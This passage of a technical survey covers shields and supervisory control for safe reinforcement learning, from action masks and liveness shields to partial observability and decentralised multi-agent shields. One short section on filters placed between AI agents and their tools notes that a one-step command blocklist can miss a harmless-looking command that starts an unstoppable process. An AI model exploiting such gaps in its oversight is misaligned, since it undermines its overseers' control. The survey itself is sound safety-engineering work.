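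A learning agent that must act at every step also needs at least one allowed action at each step. The delivery drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how a one-step mask can fail to leave one. From cell 3A, flying east takes the drone to 4A or, if the wind pushes it, to 4B. Neither cell contains a building, so a one-step mask allows the move. But in 4A, flying north and flying east both risk a crash, so the mask would leave the drone with no action. A shield prevents this by forbidding the move east from 3A.

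Raman and colleagues give an example in which checking one step ahead is enough. A robot has to collect three items in order and return to its starting point. It must never make two left turns or two right turns in a row, because that would be a U-turn. While it carries all three items, it may accidentally drop the first, which is an uncontrollable event. It must then put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. Because the specification includes this recovery, the accident doesn't violate it, and the supervisor can just remove each action that would immediately break a rule.

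To enforce these rules, the supervisor has to remember the robot's last turn and its progress in picking up the items again. A mask computed only from the robot's position and direction couldn't enforce them, even though they need no lookahead. After 500,000 training episodes, the robot completed the task optimally every time with random exploration turned off.

### Learning a mask

Masks normally require someone to write down which actions are allowed in which states, which is difficult if the agent sees only images. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work between a designer and a neural network. In their example, the agent fills in a Sudoku shown as an image. The designer writes the rules in logic, such as the condition that a 1 may go into a cell only if certain other cells don't contain a 1. The network learns to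 read the image, and the program applies the rules to the result.

The training data consist of attempted actions, each labeled by whether the states before and after it satisfy the constraints. Han and colleagues report faster learning and far fewer violations in four test environments. However, the learned check covers only one step. For example, a number that isn't already in its row or column counts as allowed, even if placing it leaves another cell with no possible number.

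Checking whether an action is valid can also take a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of designing a building, where each action refines the design and finding out whether the result meets the requirements may take extensive simulations. Computing the whole mask in advance would be too slow, so the agent has to learn it by trying actions. The paper argues that penalties are a poor way to do this because they mix information about validity with information about reward. Rewards may be random and need many samples, whereas one attempt is enough to establish that an action is invalid.

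In this model, *d* known features describe every combination of a state and an action. A weighted sum of the features determines whether the action is valid, but the agent doesn't know the weights. Each attempt reveals the exact sum, and an invalid action also ends the episode. Every informative attempt gives the agent one linear equation in the *d* unknown weights. An agent that avoids actions it already knows are invalid can make at most *d* mistakes, because *d* independent equations determine all the weights. If an episode has *H* steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the total loss is at most *dH*.

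Reboul and colleagues also prove that in some environments every algorithm loses at least *H*(*d* − 1)/4 on average, given enough episodes. An agent can often do better by planning where to make its mistakes. In one of their examples, it can test the same unknown actions either at the start of an episode, where a mistake loses all *H* units of reward, or at the end, where it loses only one or two. An optimistic algorithm, which treats every untested action as valid, always tests at the start because its estimate of the reward is highest there.

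This approach suits a building design that exists only on a computer, where a mistake wastes some computing time. It cannot replace a shield, because the agent learns where the limits are by crossing them.

### Filters for AI agents

Programmers also put filters between AI agents and the tools they use. A filter that blocks a fixed list of commands checks only one step at a time, so it can miss a harmless-looking command that starts an automatic process the filter can't stop. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a supervisor based on a Petri net, placed between an agent's reasoning and its actions. It is meant to ensure safety while restricting the agent as little as possible, so its restrictions are like those of other supervisors and shields, and the paper cites work from both fields. Like any supervisor's, its guarantee can cover only the consequences included in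 its model of the system.

### What the restriction costs the learner

Agents that estimate the value of each action, as in Q-learning, don't need the trick with the scores. They can just skip the forbidden actions when they choose. But the mask also has to appear in the learning rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ allowed}} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action *a* in state *s*, *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the learning rate α determines how much each experience changes the estimate. Suppose the best allowed action in *s*′ is worth 5, and a forbidden action still has its initial estimate of 20 because the agent has never tried it. If the maximum included the forbidden action, the agent would keep choosing actions that lead to *s*′ for a reward it can never collect.

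Raman and colleagues take the maximum over only the allowed actions and keep a separate table of values for each state of the supervisor's automata. *RECREG* (2026) proves for a related rule that the values converge to the best possible under the restriction if the rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1. *β-DQN* (2025) has a similar result for a mask that excludes actions the agent has rarely tried.

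The best policy under a restriction may be worse than the best policy without one. For known, deterministic environments, *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) answers the question of whether an agent can obey a restriction while exploring and still learn the values of the unrestricted problem. Q-learning is guaranteed to find those values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Chen therefore calls a supervisor optimality-preserving if every action keeps a nonzero probability of being tried in every non-goal state.

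Let *K* be a prefix-closed specification, and suppose the supervisor permits exactly the action sequences in *K*. The theorem is that this supervisor is optimality-preserving if and only if *K* covers the environment. This means that for every non-goal state *s* and every action *a*, there is a sequence σ with

$$\delta(s_0, \sigma) = s, \qquad \sigma \in K, \qquad \sigma a \in K$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state. In other words, the agent must have at least one permitted way of reaching *s* after which it may take *a*. It doesn't matter if the supervisor forbids *a* after every other way of reaching *s*.

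Chen gives two examples in a grid of four by four cells, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right:

- The agent must never move right twice in a row. If it has just moved right from the start, it can't move right again. But it can reach the same cell by going down, right and up, and then it may move right. Every other combination of a cell and an action is possible too, so the specification covers the grid.
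- The agent may move right only immediately after moving down. It can never enter the top row by moving down, so it can never move right there, and the specification doesn't cover the grid.

Testing a specification means running its automaton in parallel with the environment and checking, for each cell, whether each action is allowed in at least one combined state. The supervisor itself needs no model of the environment because it reads only the agent's actions.

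A mask that depends only on the current state passes this test only if it removes nothing, because it forbids the same actions every time the system visits a given state. A shield that never lets a robot step off a particular cliff fails for the same reason.

But failing the test doesn't necessarily make the agent's final policy worse. In the second grid, the agent can still take a shortest route to the goal by going down, right, down, right, down and right. Passing the test also doesn't mean that the agent may carry out what it has learned. If the rewards in the first grid favoured the top row, the best unrestricted policy would move right several times in a row, and the supervisor would have to stop it. Chen's result is therefore most useful if the restriction applies only during training. If the restriction still applies afterwards, the agent should learn the restricted values, as Raman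 and colleagues' robot does.

Chen also assumes that every action is controllable, so a supervisor exists for every prefix-closed specification. If some events were uncontrollable, the designer would have to compute the largest controllable part of the specification and then test whether that part covers the environment. This part may contain fewer sequences than the full specification, so it could fail the test even if the full specification passes.

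## Can a supervisor or shield ensure that a task gets finished?

A supervisor can often guarantee that the plant is always able to finish its task, and when this is possible, there is a single most permissive supervisor that does it. Guaranteeing that the plant actually finishes is harder. In general, there is no most permissive supervisor for that, so the designer has to limit how long the plant may delay or assume that it won't delay forever.

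### Safe but stuck

The most restrictive supervisor, which forbids every controllable event, is safe whenever any supervisor is. But if it ran the coffee machine, it would forbid grinding, brewing and pouring even after a customer had pressed the button, so the machine would never make coffee.

Marked states, in which a task counts as completed, let the designer rule this out. The coffee machine's only marked state is "idle", because it returns there after pouring a cup. Let $L_m(S/G)$ be the set of strings that the plant *G* can generate under the supervisor *S* and that end in a marked state. The supervisor is nonblocking if

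$$\overline{L_m(S/G)} = L(S/G)$$

In words, every string that can occur under supervision is the beginning of a string that completes a task.

A supervisor can violate this condition by causing a deadlock or a livelock. In a deadlock, the plant is in an unmarked state and no further event can occur. In a livelock, events keep occurring, but none of them can ever lead to a marked state. The most restrictive supervisor causes a livelock in the coffee machine, since the customer can keep pressing the button but the machine never becomes idle again. If the model left out these presses, the same supervisor would cause a deadlock.

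Whether an event helps to finish a task can depend on what happened before. Ehlers and colleagues give a small plant with two controllable events, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and an uncontrollable event *u*. At the start, $c_1$ completes the task and $c_2$ leads to a dead end. After *u*, $c_2$ completes the task and $c_1$ leads to a dead end. A supervisor that always allows only $c_1$ is blocking, because *u* may occur first, but one that allows only $c_1$ at the start and only $c_2$ after *u* is nonblocking.

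A supervisor may be able to guarantee either safety or nonblocking, but not both. Suppose a plant generates an uncontrollable event *u*, then a controllable event *c*, then *u* again. The task counts as completed after *uc* and after *ucu*, but the specification allows only *uc*. The supervisor cannot prevent the first *u*. Allowing *c* then lets the second *u* follow and break the specification, while forbidding *c* leaves the plant stuck after the first *u* with the task unfinished.

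The removal algorithm therefore has to repeat both of its checks. When it removes a state from which an uncontrollable event can break the specification, other states may lose every path to a marked state. Removing those states can leave others from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.

### Why there is a most permissive nonblocking supervisor

If two supervisors are safe and nonblocking, we can build a third that permits exactly the strings that at least one of them permits, because the union of two controllable languages is controllable.

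Let σ be any string that can occur under the third supervisor. One of the two original supervisors also permits σ. Since that supervisor is nonblocking, it permits some continuation of σ that completes a task. The third supervisor permits this continuation too, so it is also nonblocking. The argument works for any number of supervisors, so combining all the safe and nonblocking supervisors gives the unique maximally permissive one.

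The result relies on the same assumption as the reduction to reactive synthesis, that the specification respects the plant's marked states. Let *K* be the set of allowed strings that complete a task. Ehlers and colleagues require that

$$K = \overline{K} \cap L_m(G)$$

where $L_m(G)$ contains all the strings with which the plant can complete a task. If the plant completes a task partway through an allowed string, the specification must accept the shorter string as well.

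Suppose the owner of the coffee machine wants cups to come in pairs, so *K* contains only strings with an even number of cups. After one cup the machine is idle, which the plant's model counts as a completed task, but the specification doesn't accept it. A supervisor that permits the first cup therefore violates the specification, and one that forbids it leaves the machine stuck once a customer has pressed the button. The designer would have to change which states of the plant are marked. In practice, designers typically avoid this problem by starting from a prefix-closed set of safe strings and defining *K* as those that end in a marked state, so the assumption always holds.

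### Supervisors that block each other

Two supervisors that are each nonblocking can block the plant when they operate together. Suppose the owner of the coffee machine keeps the supervisor that enforces the two recipes and adds a second one to save water, which forbids only a third brew for the same cup. The second supervisor is nonblocking on its own, because without the recipes the machine can pour at any time.

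With both supervisors in place, the plant can generate only events that both allow. Both allow the machine to grind twice and then brew twice. The recipe supervisor then allows pouring only after a third brew, which the water supervisor forbids. The machine is stuck with a half-finished cup, even though a cup with one grind and two brews would have satisfied both sets of rules. A single supervisor computed for both sets would forbid the second grind, so the machine would not get stuck this way.

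If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the sets of completed strings that two nonblocking supervisors permit, the combination is nonblocking exactly when

$$\overline{K_1 \cap K_2} = \overline{K_1} \cap \overline{K_2}$$

Control theorists call such languages nonconflicting. In the example, the right side contains the string "press, grind, grind", but the left side doesn't, because no recipe that satisfies both supervisors begins that way.

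Supervisors that only enforce safety can't conflict in this way, since they don't have to keep any task possible. Shields can conflict even if they only enforce safety, because a shield must always leave the agent at least one action. Suppose one shield protects a drone from collisions and another protects it from running out of power. In some position, the collision shield may allow only "north" and the battery shield only "south". Each shield is correct by itself, but no action is allowed by both. Two post-shields in a row have a similar problem, because the second may replace an action the first allowed with one it would have rejected. A designer who combines separate shields has to check that they always leave a common action, or else compute one shield for all the rules.

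### Being able to finish is not the same as finishing

A nonblocking supervisor ensures that the coffee machine can always still finish a cup, but the machine never will if the customer keeps pressing the button and no other event occurs.

If the designer instead requires the task to be finished eventually, there is no maximally permissive solution. Suppose an agent operates the machine, the coffee is ready, and the agent can either wait or pour. A shield could allow up to *n* waits and then leave "pour" as the only action. This guarantees the coffee for every *n*. But a shield that permitted everything permitted by at least one of these shields would never forbid waiting, so the agent could wait forever.

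No other shield avoids this problem, because any shield that guarantees the coffee must forbid waiting after some number of waits. A shield that allows one more wait still guarantees the coffee and is strictly more permissive.

Even among memoryless strategies, there may be no single most permissive one. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a plant can move back and forth between states 1 and 2 before it goes on to its goal. A memoryless strategy can guarantee that the plant reaches the goal by forbidding either the move from 1 to 2 or the move from 2 to 1, but each of these strategies permits the move that the other forbids.

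The union argument fails here because it applies only to finite strings. If a combination of supervisors permits a finite string, one of the original supervisors permits it. No shield for the coffee machine permits the infinite run in which the agent only waits, but each finite beginning of that run has a shield that permits it. The combination of these shields permits all of the beginnings, and because a shield decides one step at a time, it cannot then exclude the infinite run.

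### Supervisors for processes that never stop

Ramadge, and later John Thistle and Wonham, extended supervisory control to infinite sequences of events. *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2017) explains this branch of the theory and compares it with reactive synthesis. The plant and the specification are now both sets of infinite sequences. The plant's set, *A*, can include an assumption about the long run, such as that a broken machine always gets repaired eventually.

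A nonblocking supervisor can achieve a nonempty set *K* of sequences from *A* exactly when *K* is controllable in the original sense and

$$K = \mathrm{clo}(K) \cap A$$

Here clo(*K*) contains every infinite sequence whose finite beginnings are all beginnings of sequences in *K*. So if the supervisor permits every beginning of an infinite run, only an assumption about the plant can exclude that run. A union of sets that meet this condition may not meet it, as the coffee example shows, so a maximally permissive supervisor doesn't always exist.

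Thistle and Wonham compute the set of finite strings after which some supervisor could still take over and guarantee the specification, which they call the controllability prefix. A supervisor for the whole task exists if and only if this set contains the empty string. For finite automata, the computation also gives each state a rank that measures how far the plant is from making progress. Until the plant reaches a goal state, the supervisor allows a controllable event only if it lowers the rank.

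This supervisor is stricter than necessary, because some delay would do no harm. The theory cannot determine how much delay to allow, so Thistle and Wonham let the designer specify a minimum set of behaviours that the supervisor must permit, such as all runs with up to five waits.

How much the supervisor has to do depends on what the plant is guaranteed to do. In an example from Schmuck and colleagues, the plant has to visit a goal state *s* infinitely often. From state *q* it can go to *s* or take a detour *b* through state *r* and return to *q*.

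| Promise about the plant | Detour *b* | What the supervisor must do |
|---|---|---|
| It visits *s* infinitely often | controllable or uncontrollable | nothing |
| It visits *r* or *s* infinitely often | controllable | forbid *b* at some point |
| It visits *r* or *s* infinitely often | uncontrollable | no supervisor exists |

The supervisor doesn't need to intervene under the stronger assumption, because the plant will stop taking detours by itself. However, the plant could satisfy the weaker assumption by taking the detour forever.

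### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumption

Reactive synthesis usually treats such promises as the assumption *A* in a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies *A*, the controller guarantees *G*." The controller can also satisfy this statement by making *A* false. Suppose the coffee machine must keep making coffee as long as someone keeps refilling its water tank. A controller that locks the lid of the tank satisfies this specification without making any coffee.

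This happens in one of the examples from Schmuck and colleagues. The controller can take a path on which both the assumption and the guarantee hold, or one on which both fail. The standard algorithm chooses the second path because it is shorter.

Supervisory control excludes such solutions by requiring that the plant always remain able to satisfy the assumption about its long-run behavior. A supervisor couldn't lock the lid, because refilling would then be impossible. This requirement complicates the computation, which needs four nested loops instead of three. Schmuck and colleagues prove that the methods of supervisory control can solve reactive synthesis problems without violating the assumption. They prove the reverse translation only for certain classes of plants, including those with no assumption about long-run behavior.

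If a plant comes with no such promise and its inputs and outputs alternate, the two fields' algorithms reduce to the same computation with two nested loops. Games used to compute shields typically have this form, because the agent and the environment take turns and the abstraction only describes which steps are possible. For these games, the two fields therefore correspond not only for safety but also for goals that the system must reach again and again. They agree on whether such a goal can be guaranteed, although neither has a most permissive way to guarantee it.

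### When random exploration is enough

A shield that only keeps success possible is enough to ensure that the task gets finished if the agent and the environment are fair, meaning that neither avoids a possible step forever. Learning agents are often fair because they sometimes choose actions at random.

To see why this works, suppose that there are *N* states and that a marked state is always reachable. The shortest path to it then has fewer than *N* steps. If every step on such a path has a probability of at least *p*, the agent finishes within *N* steps with a probability of at least $p^N$. The probability that it still hasn't finished after *kN* steps is therefore at most

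$$(1 - p^N)^k$$

which approaches zero as *k* grows. The agent finishes with probability 1, and the shield never has to force an action. The maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor is then all that the designer needs.

The assumption can fail in several ways:

- The environment may work against the agent. A path to the goal may depend on another drone moving aside, and an opponent would never do so.
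- Exploration may fade too quickly. If the agent pours with probability $1/t^2$ in step *t*, starting from *t* = 2, there is a 50% chance that it never pours.
- Exploration may stop after training. If the final policy always waits, the machine never pours, even though the shield would permit it.

Even when the assumption holds, finishing can take far too long. If the agent must choose ten particular actions in a row and chooses each with probability 0.1, only one attempt in ten billion succeeds.

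### A shield with an adjustable limit

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that guarantees eventual success without relying on luck. It covers all ω-regular specifications, which are the sets of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. Besides safety, these include requirements such as "reach the charging station again and again". The policy gives each action a probability, and the shield changes these probabilities instead of replacing single actions.

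The shield uses a strategy template, which describes infinitely many successful strategies by three kinds of conditions:

- The agent must never take certain actions.
- It must eventually stop taking certain other actions.
- If it visits certain states infinitely often, it must also take an action from an associated "live group" infinitely often.

For the coffee machine, the template would put "pour" in a live group. The agent then must not wait forever, but it has no deadline.

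The shield turns the template into a limit while the agent is running. Let μ(*a*) be the probability that the policy gives to action *a*. The shield first computes

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if the agent must eventually stop taking } a \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in the live group } H \end{cases}$$

and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Here $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken *a*, and $n_H$ is the number of times it has had the opportunity to take an action from *H* since it last did so. The enforcement parameter γ determines how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, sets any that are no greater than a threshold θ to zero, and rescales again.

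Suppose the policy waits with probability 0.9 and pours with probability 0.1, and let γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1. After *n* waits, the probability of waiting again is

$$\frac{0.9}{1 + 0.5n}$$

It falls to 0.45 after two waits and reaches the threshold after 16, so the agent then has to pour. With γ = 0.25, the agent could wait up to 32 times. The parameters select one of the infinitely many acceptable limits, and an operator can change γ at any time, for example when a robot's battery is low.

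Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the specification if it starts from a state where this is possible. If the designer treats the environment as an opponent when computing the template, every run satisfies the specification. If the designer treats it as random, a run satisfies the specification with probability 1. The shield requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities.

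They also prove that small enough values of γ and θ keep the average reward as close as desired to that of the original policy. For goals that the agent must reach repeatedly, this result requires that the agent can get from every state to every other and that success is possible from all of them. Otherwise the agent could permanently lose its rewards by making a detour to the goal.

Templates also help with conflicts between shields. When a new goal arrives, an algorithm merges its template with the existing one and resolves any conflicts. The guarantee still holds if the agent is in a state from which it can satisfy all the goals together.

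In the main experiment, a robot moved around 383 randomly generated grids, each between 5 and 13 cells wide. Its policy maximized the average reward and ignored the region that the specification required the robot to visit infinitely often. Anand and colleagues ran the robot for 100,000 steps on each grid, once with their shield and once with a simpler method that only makes the policy more random. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot visited the region much more often. With the simpler method, the robot reached the region only by accident, so it never visited often. A larger γ led to more visits but lower rewards, and the average reward fell more steeply on grids where the region was far from the rewards.

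This comparison shows that guidance works better than random exploration, but not that this shield works better than others. The software for the two most similar earlier shields wasn't accessible, so Anand and colleagues compared theirs only with a baseline they had written themselves. They also used the shield to direct a simulated lunar lander to the landing pad, after its policy had learned to touch down safely anywhere. For this test, they provide recordings but no success rates.

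## What if the state is partly hidden or there are several supervisors?

If a supervisor can't see every event, there may be several best supervisors rather than a single most permissive one, even for a simple safety rule. If several supervisors with different views share a plant, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they can keep it both safe and able to finish its task. The same limits apply to shields for partly hidden environments and for teams of agents. Most of these shields avoid the limits by relying on stronger assumptions, such as that all agents see the same things.

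### When two histories look the same

Control theorists call an event observable if the supervisor sees it and unobservable otherwise. This is independent of whether the supervisor can forbid the event. Let *P*(σ) be the string σ with its unobservable events deleted. If *P*(σ) = *P*(σ′), the two strings look the same to the supervisor, so it must allow the same events after both.

A prefix-closed specification *K* is observable if, for all strings σ and σ′ in *K* with *P*(σ) = *P*(σ′) and every controllable event *e*,

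$$\sigma e \in K \;\text{ and }\; \sigma' e \in L(G) \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma' e \in K$$

In words, *K* never requires the supervisor to allow an event after one string and forbid it after another that looks the same.

*On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) and *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Processes with Partial Observations* (Cieslak and colleagues, 1988) established when a supervisor with limited sensors can achieve exactly a given language *K*. If *K* is nonempty, prefix-closed and contains only strings the plant can generate, such a supervisor exists if and only if *K* is controllable (no uncontrollable event can take the plant outside *K*) and observable.

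Observability is necessary because a supervisor that allows *e* after σ also allows it after σ′, so the plant can generate σ′*e*. If both conditions hold, the following supervisor achieves *K*:

$$S(\sigma) = E_{uc} \cup \{e \in E_c : \sigma' e \in K \text{ for some } \sigma' \in K \text{ with } P(\sigma') = P(\sigma)\}$$

The supervisor allows a controllable event if the event is legal after at least one string that fits the observations. Observability guarantees that the event is then legal after every such string in *K* after which it can occur.

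### A press with an unseen guard

Suppose a factory press has a safety guard that can open (*u*) before the press starts (*a*). The supervisor can lock the guard but has no sensor on it, so *u* is controllable but unobservable. The supervisor can both detect and prevent *a*. The plant can generate only the strings ε, *u*, *a* and *ua*. The press must not start with the guard open, so the specification *K* = {ε, *u*, *a*} excludes *ua*.

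This specification is controllable, because the supervisor can forbid both events. But it is not observable. The press may start after ε and must not start after *u*, and these two strings look the same. The supervisor therefore has to make one decision about *a* that covers both cases:

| Supervisor | Strings the plant can generate | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| forbids *u*, allows *a* | ε, *a* | yes |
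| allows *u*, forbids *a* | ε, *u* | yes |
| forbids both | ε | yes |
| allows both | ε, *u*, *a*, *ua* | no |

Neither of the first two supervisors can be made more permissive, because allowing any further string would mean allowing both events. Each forbids something the other permits, so there is no single most permissive supervisor.

With full observation, the union of two enforceable specifications is enforceable. Here {ε, *a*} and {ε, *u*} are both observable, but their union is not. The first supervisor can safely let the press start only because it has locked the guard. Combining its permissions with the second supervisor's unlocks the guard, so we can no longer conclude that starting the press is safe.

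### Normality and its price

The usual remedy is a stricter condition that Lin and Wonham called normality. A prefix-closed *K* is normal if it contains every string the plant can generate that looks like a string in *K*. Every normal specification is observable, because σ′*e* looks like σ*e* whenever σ′ looks like σ.

A union of normal languages is normal. If a string looks like a string in the union of two normal languages, it looks like a string in one of them and therefore belongs to that language. So every specification has a largest part that is both controllable and normal, although that part may be empty.

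The drawback is that the supervisor can never forbid an unobservable event. If σ is in *K* and the plant can generate σ*u*, then *K* must also contain σ*u*, because the two strings look the same to the supervisor. For the press, this rules out locking the guard. The largest normal part of the specification is {ε, *u*}, so the press never starts, even though it could have run safely with the guard locked.

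*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and Its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2015) proposed a condition weaker than normality that unions also preserve. It can permit more behavior than normality does, but it gives the same result for the press.

If the supervisor sees every controllable event, any specification that is controllable and observable is also normal, so requiring normality adds no restriction. This holds because a plant string that looks the same as a string in *K* must also stay in *K*. An uncontrollable event can't take it out, because *K* is controllable. A controllable event can't either, because it is visible and therefore also occurs at the matching point of the string in *K*, where it is legal, and observability then makes it legal in both strings. The press example depends on an event that the supervisor can forbid but not see.

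### Shields that keep track of possible states

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compute shields for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent's observations may not reveal the state. Their shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of all states the environment could be in, given the actions and observations so far. It allows an action only if the agent can still satisfy the specification from every belief support that could result.

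Suppose a worker may have left a press's guard open overnight. The belief support in the morning is {open, shut}, so the shield forbids starting the press. If the agent checks the guard and finds it shut, the belief support shrinks to {shut} and the shield allows the agent to start the press.

This shield avoids the problem of the press example because it sees every action the agent takes. All controllable events are therefore observable, so a most permissive shield exists in principle. But an environment with *n* states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, and finding a safe policy takes exponential time in the worst case. In the experiments, computing each shield still took at most a few minutes.

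Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six grid tasks, such as driving a rover with limited fuel and noisy position readings. The table gives the average number of violations per task for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode:

| | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
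| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two rows, agents learned with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. The gradual method then applied the shield with decreasing probability, so the agents learned to avoid most unsafe actions themselves.

Giving the agent the belief support without the shield helped it learn faster but didn't make it safe, because the belief support doesn't include the consequences of actions. The shield also didn't remove the need for a good policy. In a task where the agent has to escape from a faster robot, an agent acting at random reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

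*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the computation by dividing the task into subproblems. According to its abstract, agents stayed safe in environments a hundred times larger than other leading model-based methods could handle. Dividing the task makes the older approach more practical but doesn't change what a shield can enforce.

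### Several supervisors with different views

Large plants often have several supervisors, each with its own sensors and actuators. In the standard arrangement, an event can occur only if every supervisor that controls it allows it. In *Think Globally, Act Locally*, Rudie and Wonham (1992) found the condition under which such supervisors can together achieve a specification exactly.

They call the condition co-observability. Suppose σ is in *K*, and the plant can generate a controllable event *e* next, but σ*e* is not in *K*. Then at least one supervisor *i* that controls *e* must be able to tell that *e* is illegal:

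$$\text{there is no } \sigma' \in K \text{ with } P_i(\sigma') = P_i(\sigma) \text{ and } \sigma' e \in K$$

where $P_i$ deletes the events that supervisor *i* can't see. For a nonempty, prefix-closed *K* of strings the plant can generate, suitable supervisors exist if and only if *K* is controllable and co-observable. An event counts as uncontrollable here if none of the supervisors can forbid it.

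In the press example, suppose supervisor 1 observes and controls the guard, and supervisor 2 observes and controls the press. The specification is not co-observable, because only supervisor 2 can prevent the press from starting and it can't observe the guard. If supervisor 1 can also prevent the start, the specification becomes co-observable, because supervisor 1 can forbid the start whenever the guard is open and supervisor 2 can always allow it.

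With a single supervisor, co-observability is the same as observability, so there may again be several best solutions. However, Rudie and Willems (1995) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* that testing a given specification for co-observability takes polynomial time for a fixed number of supervisors.

### One shield for the whole team

The simplest way to shield several agents is to treat them as one. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) assumes that all agents see the complete joint state and that a central shield sees all their chosen actions. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. This is the single-agent construction with a larger set of actions, so neither observability nor co-observability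 is a problem.

The main limitation is state explosion. In four grid maps where agents had to reach targets without colliding, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents. With two agents, the shield prevented all collisions, and on three of the maps it also led to higher rewards than the same learning method without a shield. Raising the penalty for collisions was a poor substitute, because agents using a simpler learning method then stopped trying to reach their targets on two of the maps.

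Factored shielding handles more agents by dividing the map into blocks and computing a separate shield for each block. An agent can cross a border only if one shield allows it to leave and the other allows it to join. Otherwise, it stays where it is. In two tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other.

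Factored shields resemble the small supervisors that control engineers write for large factories, and they can also be too strict. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents get stuck at borders because the shields on the two sides, which don't share information, reject safe moves. It proposes shields that change with the agents' positions, so that nearby agents can share one.

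### Giving each agent its own shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for communication while the agents are running. They compute a central shield in advance and split it into one shield per agent. The local shields have to meet two conditions:

- **Cartesian:** if each agent picks any action from its own list, the resulting joint action is safe.
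- **Unambiguous:** each local shield can work out its next state without knowing which actions the other agents took.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example of how the first condition restricts agents. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. A central shield can allow the other three combinations, but to do the same with separate lists, both lists would have to include 1, and the agents could then both choose it. With separate lists, one agent must therefore choose 0 if the other is to choose freely.

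This has the same structure as the press example. Either agent can safely choose 1 as long as the other doesn't, neither agent's shield can react to the other's choice, and there are two best solutions. If each agent instead avoided every action that could be unsafe for some choice by the other, both could choose only 0.

The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues makes this choice arbitrarily. It starts from one safe joint action, such as (0, 0), and tries to add one action at a time. Adding 1 for agent 1 makes (1, 0) possible, which is safe, so the algorithm keeps it. Adding 1 for agent 2 would then make (1, 1) possible, which is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects it. Agent 1 therefore has right of way, but agent 2 would have had it if its action had been tried first. The result is guaranteed to be maximally permissive if the central shield already meets both conditions.

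In practice, the loss was small. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions. In the grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of these and the local shields 22.07. Average returns with local shields ranged from 8.1 points lower to 3.3 points higher than with the central shield, with no collisions in either case. These figures come from tasks in which the agents are rarely close enough for their choices to conflict.

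The method still assumes that all agents see the same safety-relevant information, so it avoids the hardest part of the decentralised problem, in which each supervisor sees something different. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis later removed the need for a model and a safety specification in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but only for teams that observe the full state.

### What no algorithm can decide

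Co-observability tests whether supervisors can achieve exactly *K*, but a designer would often accept any useful part of *K*. If safety is the only requirement, checking whether a safe part exists is easy, because the most restrictive supervisors need no information. If the plant must also stay able to complete its task, *Undecidability in Decentralized Supervision* (Thistle, 2005) showed that no algorithm can decide in every case whether supervisors with different views can guarantee both.

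Stavros Tripakis, who also worked on the decentralised shields, had found a related barrier. His *Undecidable Problems of Decentralized Observation and Control on Regular Languages* (2004) considers observers who each record the events they see and control nothing. After the run, someone compares the complete records and tries to tell whether the run was legal. The specification is "jointly observable" if this is always possible. An algorithm can test this property for one observer, but Tripakis proved that no algorithm can do so for two or more, even if finite automata describe both the plant and the specification. The records may be arbitrarily long, and they don't show how one observer's events were interleaved with another's. He used this result to prove that a related control problem is also undecidable.

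The control results apply to supervisors that can't communicate and may use unlimited memory of what they have seen. These results don't rule out solving particular cases, or restricting the supervisors until the problem becomes decidable.

### Shields for agents that see different things

In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) allow each agent to have its own observations. They cite the undecidability results and conclude that, because their algorithm always terminates, it must sometimes fail even when a shield exists.

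However, the problem they define is easier than the undecidable one. Each local shield chooses its list of actions from the current observation alone, so with finitely many observations and actions there are only finitely many such shields. A program could in principle try every combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Their algorithm can still miss a solution because it has to find safe lists for every state the central shield lets the team reach, including states that stricter local shields would avoid.

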